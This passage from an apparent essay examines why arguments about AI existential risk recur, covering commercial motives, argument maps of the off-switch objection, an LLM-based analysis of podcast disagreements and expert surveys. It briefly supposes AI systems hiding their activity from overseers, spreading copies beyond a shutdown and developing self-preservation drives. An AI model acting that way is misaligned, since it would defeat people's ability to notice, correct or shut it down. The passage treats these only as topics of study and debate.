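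The objection that AI risk is science fiction has a similar weakness. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that everyone knows the story of runaway AI because it is "a persistent trope of science fiction". The argument does have roots in fiction, including Williamson's machines that guard people too well. Because a familiar story is easy to picture, this is a reason to suspect that the danger feels more probable than it is, but not a reason to think it unreal. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one.

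### "It is hype that serves AI companies"

Warning that its product might end the world could help an AI company attract investors, because it makes the product sound powerful. Such warnings could also lead to rules that are too expensive for small rivals to follow, and they can draw criticism away from what the company is doing now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru distrusts people who praise AI's potential and then turn to warning about it.

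Some people in the industry share part of this suspicion. According to 金融界's *英伟达、Meta等AI巨头质疑Anthropic“过度警告”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google considered setting up a self-regulatory body for AI companies. They dropped the plan because the heads of Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX feared it would concentrate power in the leading AI companies.

Other evidence doesn't fit the charge well. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would presumably let its staff describe it, but in 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. There is also evidence that slowing down costs money. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. On Monday, shares of SoftBank,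 one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 percent, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Frightening descriptions of AI could still attract money, though, as long as nobody slows down.

### The same charge against skeptics

Skeptics can have commercial motives too. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks those companies should "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that the head of Meta expects market forces to make AI safe.

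In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether companies might manufacture doubt about superintelligence. Tobacco companies had done this from the 1950s about whether smoking caused cancer, promoting the idea that the science was unsettled so that governments would not regulate. Baum distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand a question, from politicized skepticism, which has some other aim, though he admitted that one person can have both motives.

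He found only hints of the second kind. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and a survey of 45 projects to build AGI had found just two that dismissed concerns about its risks. The clearest hints came from academics protecting their field. Early AI researchers had made ambitious predictions that failed, and after a critical report in 1973, the British government's science council sharply cut its support for AI. Researchers who remembered this had reason to dislike talk of superintelligence.

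Baum expected politicized doubt about superintelligence to be unusually effective if it arose. The people who know most about AI often build it, whereas cancer research did not depend on tobacco farmers. Superintelligence is also hard to test safely before it exists, so sincere doubt will last a long time, and others can use it for political ends.

In September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the same of climate change, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He argued that limits on AI would help China. This looks like politicized skepticism in Baum's sense, but Trump may also believe what he says.

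### When a motive is evidence

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's new model is dangerous, and then an employee says it is. If employees would say so 80 percent of the time when a model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, the listener should raise the estimate to about 47 percent. If employees profit from such warnings and would give them 80 percent of the time whether or not the model is dangerous, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. Showing that employees would give the warning regardless is a reason to ignore it, but not a reason to think the model is safer than the listener first thought.

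For the same reason, testimony deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to offer it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could criticise it freely. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Their departures are evidence that they were sincere, though they could still be wrong.

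Motives are irrelevant to whether an argument's premises are true. Russell's calculation about the coffee robot gives the same result whether or not the person doing it owns shares in Nvidia. LeCun's motives are likewise irrelevant to whether he is right that designers can add a penalty.

Most real arguments combine reasoning that anyone can check with facts that readers take on trust. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. His job is a reason to ask whether different examples would have supported a different conclusion, but it doesn't affect whether Newsom signed the bills on deepfakes, which anyone can look up.

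The plaintiffs in a September 2026 lawsuit keep the two questions apart better than most people in the debate do. Four subscribers to AI products claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law when their leaders publicly agreed on slowing down, because slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, rejects the executives' arrangement but accepts the danger they warn about, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies determine how safe it is.

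### Do interests explain the repetition?

People's interests can shape what they sincerely believe through motivated reasoning, in which they examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. If this explains why objections to AI risk keep recurring, we would expect people to take positions that benefit them, change their views when their interests change, and say little when they have no stake.

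The evidence moderately supports the first prediction. On the Monday after Amodei's call, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 percent and an index of chipmakers fell almost 6 percent, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1 and 2 percent. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, quotes an analyst who explained that companies that buy chips could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they have. Huang's opposition and the support of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, fit this pattern, but Zuckerberg's opposition does not. One day's prices are also a rough guide to anyone's interests, especially since investors were worrying about oil and interest rates that day too.

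Baum noted that a company can avoid regulation either by doubting the danger or by voicing concern and seeming responsible. If the same interest can lead to either response, people cannot predict the response from the interest, even if a defender of the theory could explain Zuckerberg's position by saying that he disliked letting his rivals set the pace.

Eric Schmidt is a suggestive case for the second prediction. In 2016, as executive chairman of Google's parent company, he suggested that people would notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. By 2023 he had left the company and was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse. But ChatGPT had appeared by then, so new evidence may have changed his mind. The academics' motive for skepticism also weakened after 2012, when money poured into AI, but the objections continued.

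The third prediction fails. Molloy and Leitl had no AI company to protect when they argued on the Extropians list in 2000, and neither did Carrico or his readers in 2007. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who works outside the AI companies, answered the Anthropic employees' warnings in 2026 with an essay called *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. These people may have cared about their reputations or about being right, but nearly everyone who argues, on either side, cares about those things.

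Money therefore cannot explain where the objections come from, but it can help explain which ones the public hears and when. The view that the danger is exaggerated already existed when Huang's company needed it, and his position gives him a much larger audience than anyone had on a mailing list. Rebuttals do little to stop people who repeat an objection because it is useful to them.

Accusations of self-interest are among the easiest objections to repeat, because almost any proposal benefits somebody. Republican lawmakers called the companies' warnings a money grab in the same month that Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump also said that slowing down would benefit China, while Chinese state media called the same proposal an American plan to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy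 that helps China*).

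## Argument maps and where the two sides part

Interests help explain who repeats an objection, but not what the two sides disagree about. Argument maps are one way to find that out. They are diagrams or structured lists that show which claims support or attack which others. People have mapped debates about AI since the 1990s, and three researchers recently used language models to map the arguments in hundreds of podcast interviews.

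### How to build one

The off-switch objection makes a good small example. To map it:

1. State the conclusion as a full sentence that somebody could deny. "We can switch it off" is too vague, because it could mean only that a switch exists. The objector needs the stronger claim that people will shut down a dangerous AI before it does permanent damage.
2. List the premises the speaker gives. There are usually two: people can cut off the power or computing of any machine they run, and an AI without power or computing can do nothing.
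3. Link each supporting or attacking claim to the exact claim it bears on. Suppose a critic says that by then hospitals may depend on the AI. This attacks neither premise, since the switch would still work.
4. Add the premises the speaker left out. An attack that hits none of the stated premises usually means that one is missing. Here it is that whoever controls the switch will be willing to use it.
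5. Mark the claims that one side accepts and the other rejects.

The result looks like this:

- People will shut down a dangerous AI before it does permanent damage.
  - Stated premise: people can cut off the power or computing of any machine they run.
  - Stated premise: an AI without power or computing can do nothing.
  - Unstated premise: people will notice the danger in time.
    - Attack: a capable AI could hide what it is doing.
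      - Reply: less capable AIs will try this first and do it badly, so people will learn what to look for.
  - Unstated premise: whoever controls the switch will be willing to use it.
    - Attack: by then hospitals and banks may depend on the AI.
  - Unstated premise: the switch will reach every copy.
    - Attack: some copies may run in other countries.
      - Reply: the most capable AI needs huge data centres, which governments can find.

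The argument needs all five premises, so refuting any one of them defeats it, although the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. Both sides mostly accept the two stated premises, at least for today's AI, so an objector can't settle the dispute by repeating them. The reply about clumsy AIs assumes that AI will improve in small steps, and two people who agree about everything else on the map can still disagree about that.

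The philosopher Jeffrey Yoshimi suggests testing whether a reply belongs on a map by turning the claim into a question and checking whether the reply is an attempt to answer it. "AI companies issue these warnings to attract investors" is not an attempt to answer "Will people shut down a dangerous AI in time?", so it does not belong on this map, however often people say it.

### Horn's map of the Turing debate

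In *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (1998), Robert Horn imagined Turing coming back from the dead to ask whether everyone now agreed that computers could think. He would learn that almost 400 scholars had been arguing about it for 48 years, but nobody could give him a serious answer if he asked where the argument stood.

Horn and three colleagues tried to supply one. Yoshimi (2004) recalls in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* that they read over 400 academic articles and books between 1992 and 1997. They extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors and sorted them into 77 regions, such as "Can Computers be Creative?" The maps filled seven sheets, each three feet by four, according to the conference notice *Can Computers Think?* (1999).

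Each box on the sheets summarises one argument, and each arrow shows that one argument supports, disputes or reinterprets another. The maps do not include a verdict. Horn reported that this frustrated many students and that many scholars who saw the maps asked, "So, what's the answer?"

Two of the team's eleven inclusion rules limit what the maps can show about recurrence. When several authors had made similar arguments, the team kept only the earliest or the best-known version. This makes the debate look less repetitive than it was, whereas catalogues like Yampolskiy's can make it look more so. The team also left out e-mail and online forums, and therefore the Extropians list, because it considered arguments there too short-lived and unfinished.

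Yoshimi uses "thread" to mean a chain of arguments in which each disputes the one before. Most threads on the maps ended within five or six arguments, because it gets harder to answer the last point without drifting to a new one. A premise that nobody questioned in an early round often became the target later. LeCun's exchange with Russell similarly moved from survival instincts to whether people would correct a bad objective in time. If threads are short and each new one starts from the beginning, most people will mainly hear the opening arguments, which may help explain why the debates repeat.

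The debate continued after 1998, and the maps soon looked dated. The list of titles in *Visual maps of the historical arguments in the topic, “Can computers think?”* puts neural networks, then usually called connectionist networks, on the fifth sheet with the question of whether computers can think in images. Neural networks have since become the main method in AI. The doubts Narayanan raised in 2026 about machine creativity would go in a region that Horn's team had already drawn, but the systems he was discussing did not exist at the time.

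### Mapping the risk itself

Horn's maps are mainly relevant to P1. In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of disputed questions about whether people can get advanced AI to do what they intend. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the diagram in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019).

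Most of the boxes in the map are questions. One is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, and another is whether AI will improve in a sudden jump. Arrows lead from the possible answers to the dangers and research plans that each answer makes more plausible. For example, people who expect no jump have more reason to rely on trial and error. Cottier and Shah wrote that sudden jumps had been central to the early arguments for AI risk and had probably attracted the most debate, but that support for the idea had fallen in the previous few years.

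The diagram was drawn for researchers who already took the danger seriously. It leaves out claims that seemed uncontroversial among them, including the orthogonality thesis, which some of the critics in earlier sections reject. Even some sympathetic readers disagreed with the diagram. One asked why an arrow pointed where it did and suggested a different target.

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extended this diagram and put it into software that can attach a probability to each box. An invented example shows the benefit of adding numbers. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree that people have a 90 percent chance of noticing a dangerous AI in time if progress is gradual and a 20 percent chance if it is sudden. They also agree that the off switch works 90 percent of the time once people notice. The optimist puts the chance of sudden progress at 10 percent and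 the pessimist at 80 percent. The optimist's chance of a successful shutdown is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 75 percent. The same calculation gives the pessimist about 31 percent.

The software can then recalculate with one number changed. If engineers built a perfect switch, the figures would rise to 83 and 34 percent, putting the two people further apart. If the two agreed about the speed of progress, the gap would disappear. A map with numbers can show which research would bring two people closer to agreement, which is hard to see from the arrows alone.

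Getting the numbers was harder. The team planned to ask experts for them, but in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* it was still asking readers how to proceed. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating such maps, the team did build a demonstration that combined Carlsmith's step-by-step argument with an outside-view estimate, which is based on how similar cases have turned out.

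The way someone draws an argument map can also determine the result. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) multiplies a long series of probabilities, as Carlsmith does, and admits that with this structure "small probabilities are nearly guaranteed". It argues that the result is fair if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the other steps have succeeded. For instance, it puts the risk of disruption by war higher in a world on track to build transformative AI than in the world at large. That is a good defence of the arithmetic, but someone who thinks there are many routes to powerful AI would draw a different map and get a higher number.

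Work of this kind continues, mostly on narrower questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, focuses on people misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons and on some kinds of loss of control. It sets out questions for other researchers and does not offer a complete model of any risk.

### What podcast guests disagree about

The largest study of where the two sides disagree is *Why They Disagree*, which Koçak and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast (April 2018 to March 2026), except two that were unavailable. Fridman interviews scientists, executives and writers, usually for two or three hours.

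Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision at every step. The models sorted the premises into five types, illustrated here with claims from the off-switch debate:

- Factual premises describe what is or was the case, such as "The leading AI systems run in large data centres."
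- Forecasts describe what will happen, such as "AI will improve gradually."
- Causal premises describe what leads to what, such as "Gradual progress gives people time to add safeguards."
- Definitional premises fix what a word covers, such as "Controlling an AI means being able to shut it down."
- Evaluative premises describe what is good or bad, such as "A small risk of extinction is unacceptable."

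The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one. They dropped 40 pairs in which one person had supplied both conclusions, which left 9,182. They used the models to check whether one speaker could hold both conclusions in a pair at once, and the models classified 82 percent of the pairs as incompatible. The figure was 37 percent for conclusions about AI and jobs, and 26 percent for conclusions about AI and human relationships, where many apparent opponents were talking about different things.

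In the conflicting pairs, the models looked for divergences, meaning points where the two speakers made incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence was derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled some other point, and a root if it did not depend on any other divergence. The models found 19,499 divergences about existential risk, of which 12,761 were roots.

People who talk mostly about facts will disagree about facts fairly often just by chance. The researchers therefore compared each type's share of the root divergences with its share of all the premises in the same pairs:

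| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the roots of the disagreements. Facts are the most common type of premise, but the speakers disagree about them only half as often as chance would predict. Definitions account for one root in 25, which is fewer than chance would predict, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports on a project where skeptics and worried forecasters argued with each other directly, reached a similar result.

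The debate about relationships suggests that the method can find disputes over values and words when there are any. Evaluative claims made up 30 percent of the roots in that debate and definitions 10 percent, because guests disagreed about whether friendship with a machine counts as friendship. But that part of the study is small, and neither figure is clearly above what chance would produce.

These results support real cruxes more than the other four candidate explanations for recurrence. If the sides mainly disagree about what will happen and what causes what, evidence could in principle change their minds. But much of that evidence isn't available yet, so for now people can keep repeating their forecasts.

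The researchers also grouped the speakers' reasoning by the causal story behind it, and found 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones. In the optimistic stories, ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence soon, eight thought the danger was human misuse, and five said that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals. Four relied on oversight and shutdown, and two on rival AIs keeping each other in check. The most common pessimistic story, from twelve speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would push humanity aside. Several of these stories were already circulating on the Extropians mailing list in 2000.

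### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

The method can compare two people who have never debated each other. One example compares LeCun, from episode 416, with Yampolskiy, from episode 431. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes that guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

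LeCun expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first and add safeguards at each stage, much as engineers refined the turbojet over decades. Yampolskiy answers that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. The models found seven divergences between them and classed three as roots:

- A forecast: will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
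- A causal claim: can good AIs make the failures of bad ones recoverable?
- A factual claim: does the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

The other four depend on the forecast. For example, the two men also disagree about whether safeguards can make an AI reliably obedient, but in the models' analysis, this disagreement would resolve if they agreed about how AI will develop. The objections to P3 also shared an assumption about the speed of progress.

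However, the two conclusions may not conflict. A risk can be manageable even if nobody can guarantee safety, as with air travel. LeCun might accept a small remaining risk that Yampolskiy would not, in which case they would partly disagree about how much risk is acceptable. That is an evaluative question, but the models listed no evaluative divergence between the two. In 2019, Bengio had raised the same possibility about LeCun and Russell.

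A second comparison fits the five types less well. The investor Marc Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable, while Yudkowsky described a specific way for an AI to escape its operators. The researchers say the two partly disagree about what kind of claim counts as evidence, but their scheme has no category for such disagreements. When the models labelled a disagreement "epistemic", the researchers reclassified it as evaluative, and they acknowledge that the scheme does not separate the two. The study therefore cannot show how often the two sides disagree about standards of evidence.

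### How far to trust the figures

The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, all from one podcast whose host chooses the guests. A speaker with several conclusions appears in hundreds of pairs. The researchers accounted for this repetition in their margins of error, and the results for causal claims, forecasts and facts held up. But nobody knows whether politicians or people arguing online would divide in the same way.

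Language models also did nearly all the judging. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, which is reassuring about the first stage. But they compared the chains with summaries that the models had written, and they did not check the later decisions about which conclusions conflict and why. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflict that GPT-4.1 settled on in 74 percent of cases and agreed on its exact location in 60 percent. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same type about 85 percent of the time.

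The study covers what people said in public, and the researchers note that these statements may differ from their private reasons. An executive who doubts the danger because regulation would hurt his company is unlikely to give that as a reason.

The low figure for definitions needs the most caution, because speakers left about 40 percent of their definitional premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Suppose one guest thinks AI is "under control" as long as somebody can shut it down, and another thinks it must also do what people want. If neither explains this, a model could easily record their dispute as one about what causes a loss of control. Some disputes about words may therefore be hidden among the causal claims, and finding them would require a separate test for verbal disputes.

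### Why maps have not ended the debate

Maps take a lot of work to build and keep up to date. Russell McBride, one of Horn's co-authors, reported almost 600 claims in 1997, and a year later the published maps had over 800. The preface to the thesis on automated mapping thanks the 2022 project's team for showing that such models were possible, "even if arduously manual". Language models have reduced this work, as the podcast study shows, so upkeep may soon be less of an obstacle.

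Getting people to use a map is harder. Horn's maps came as wall posters, and editing the whole 2022 model required an expensive software licence. Horn hoped that maps would reduce repetition, because it is "all too easy to repeat an argument that has already been made" in some obscure place. That can work only if people look at the map before they speak, and a podcast guest or a senator has little reason to do so.

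People who do study a map can still disagree about how strong each argument is. Horn deliberately left that judgment to the reader. The 2022 project tried to address the disagreement by adding probabilities, but Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence to base them on, so experts often rely on their best guesses. Two experts can enter different guesses in the same map and each get a precise estimate that reflects what they already believed.

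An argument map is also never complete. Yoshimi contrasts it with an explorer's map, where the unknown territory lies at the edges, because someone can attack any claim in a debate at any time. New technology makes such attacks more likely. For example, the claim that people would keep AI off the internet looked much stronger before companies started selling AI agents that work online.

There is little evidence that argument maps help people. Yoshimi says they can save time, prevent redundant argument and teach critical thinking. Horn quotes a graduate student who said the maps would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year. This is plausible for someone learning a subject, but it is one person's estimate and doesn't show whether maps help opponents agree. Koçak and colleagues expect their method to help undecided onlookers and policymakers, even if LeCun and Yampolskiy never change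 their minds.

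## Misunderstanding, and newcomers who start the argument afresh

People who have repeatedly answered the off-switch objection are likely to complain that the other side doesn't understand the argument or hasn't read the replies. These are different problems, though people often conflate them. Two people who misunderstand each other can argue for years while each refutes something the other never claimed. An objection can also recur without any misunderstanding, because after one objector accepts the reply and leaves, a newcomer raises the same objection.

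If misunderstanding prolongs the dispute, careful exchange should bring people's views together. If the cause is turnover, veterans should drop the simple objections while newcomers keep raising them. In a hypothetical debate where the number of participants doubles every two years and nobody leaves, half of them will always have joined within the last two years. Even if everyone gave up the off-switch objection after two years, up to half of the participants could be making it at any time, and a listener might conclude that nobody was learning.

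### Two complaints from September 2000

The Extropians list has an early example of each complaint. On 7 September 2000, while Molloy was arguing for his police force of AIs, Leitl warned him that any really smart AI in contact with people would be only a step or two from getting free. "Read the archives, we've talked about this before," he added. The subscribers' earlier discussion of how to contain an AI was in old messages, and typing a new message was much less work for Molloy than looking for the answer.

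Later that month Yudkowsky complained that he had been explaining himself for weeks and that it didn't "seem to have any effect whatsoever". He wrote that nobody was even bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals. Newcomers are a poor explanation here, because he had presumably been talking to many of the same people throughout. He evidently thought they were missing the point, but they may have understood the distinction and decided that it didn't matter.

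Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, told him that he needed other people to understand his project and would have to learn to motivate them. He replied that he needed only a few people, most of whom would almost certainly "Get It on the first try", and that learning to deal with people was no longer such a high priority for him. This may be a sensible way to recruit for a project, but anyone who doesn't get it on the first try keeps their objection and can pass it on.

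### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts what they believed about the risk and how well they knew the ideas behind it. (P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the large machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics and a sixth worked in industry. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

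Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
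| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
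| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Three of the oldest objections, about distance, tools and the off switch, each had the support of more than a third of the experts. At least 19 percent must also have held two views that seem to conflict, since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to worry about. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

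Many of the experts hardly knew the vocabulary of AI safety. In the survey's detailed results, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the idea. Thirty-three percent had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI to pursue human values reliably. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

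The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected AI to be a tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always turn AI off, and tended to want AGI sooner. People who expected AI to develop drives of its own tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophes. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", and thinks some of the disagreement comes from how experts conceive of AI. Newcomers could produce the same pattern, because someone who has read none of the replies may hold all the simple objections at once. So could a general attitude, since someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may agree with any reassuring statement.

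The people least familiar with the terms were also the least concerned. Field suggests that skepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

### Does learning the terms make people worry?

The link between familiarity and concern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Among those who knew the idea well or fairly well, 29 percent still expected AI to be a tool without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

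Answers differed more by familiarity with scalable oversight. Only 15 percent of those who knew the term thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't. Part of this gap probably comes from the safety researchers, most of whom Field found through the same fellowship programme that supported the survey. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so it looks as if only seven of them answered. Their average for the off-switch statement was 1.29, which is too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15 percent to a little over 20 percent.

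Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the terms makes people worry. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about it, and other worried people wrote much of what they read. Similarly, people who can name the twelve apostles are probably more likely than average to be Christian, but we wouldn't expect learning the names to convert an atheist.

People can also have an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent of the experts thought advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least one in seven must have believed this while barely knowing the term. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a skeptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that people worry because they don't understand how AI works.

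About nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply, which adds to the uncertainty. Skeptics are more common than the survey suggests if people who already cared about AI safety were keener to take part, and less common if annoyed skeptics were keener. A low response rate does not prove that a survey is biased, though. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, heard from only 15 percent of the researchers they contacted in 2023. But they had 2,778 respondents, paid people to take part, told them little about the subject beforehand and found no sign of serious bias when they looked for it.

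Field also ran an experiment, a better test of whether exposure to the arguments changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One was Russell's summary of the alignment worry. Another came from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

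Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and it hardly mattered which passage people read. Field sees this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. It may be, but only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, whereas Yudkowsky had tried for weeks.

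### People who stop listening

People who know the arguments for AI risk well could be more concerned than others even if the arguments were bad. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes an explanation by the economist Philip Trammell. When people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, those who are unconvinced leave, and those who find it convincing enough stay to hear replies to their remaining objections. After several rounds, most of the people who have heard the whole case believe it, because most of those who would have rejected it have already left.

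Suppose an argument has five steps, and each step persuades 70 percent of the people who hear it, whether or not the conclusion is true, and the rest stop listening. Of 1,000 people who start, 168 are left after the fifth step, and all of them believe the conclusion. If all 1,000 had listened to the end, most would have rejected at least one step. The believers can't easily notice this, because everyone they know who has studied the whole argument agrees with them, and every skeptic they meet left over a step that most people who heard it accepted.

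People who leave the debate early also keep objections in circulation. Someone who left after the first round in 2010 is no longer a newcomer and may understand the opening argument very well. But they never heard the reply to their objection, so they can go on repeating it for decades.

A reader called Raemon had become more convinced of the danger over four years, partly because critics' replies, including Hanson's, did not seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that poor replies are some evidence for a claim, but thought that the filter still limits how much anyone can learn from arguments. Hanson is an odd example of a critic who missed the point, because he and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would decide their dispute.

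The same filter can work on skeptics. A reader who finds the first article against AI risk convincing may read five more, while one who finds it silly probably won't. So agreement among well-read skeptics isn't strong evidence that they're right, either.

### What newcomers do with the argument

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, putting some of the main arguments to them and asking what they thought. Field later used 42 of the transcripts to choose the survey's nine statements. Most of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

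Their objections were still familiar. Some said that engineers would not give a system an objective that caused such problems, which was LeCun's answer to Russell. Others said that people or other AIs would oversee the system, as Molloy had proposed in 2000, or that testing would catch any faults before release. It seems unlikely that many of them had picked these up from an old mailing list. People can apparently come up with the standard objections by themselves within an hour of hearing the argument. The turnover explanation depends on this, because it has to account for objections from people who never met the earlier objectors.

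Some researchers accepted the argument without knowing the terms. Fifty-five of the researchers said at some point that it was valid to worry that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Thirty of the 55 had not heard of AI alignment.

When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a lot for a single conversation, and far more than Field's short passages achieved. But the effect may have been small, and may not have brought them closer to agreement. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated, so the share among all interviewees was probably lower.

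In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared newcomers with people who already knew the arguments. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2026 he summarised the book's case in a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

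Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Those who had known least moved most (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before):

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
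|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what one would expect if most of the veterans had already heard Soares's arguments. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, but that is too few to establish a trend.

The results fit less well with Field's suggestion that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Before the talk, familiarity made no significant difference to people's estimates. By the end, people who had known less beforehand tended to be more worried. Whether newcomers are more or less worried than informed people seems to depend on which newcomers a researcher asks and what they have just heard.

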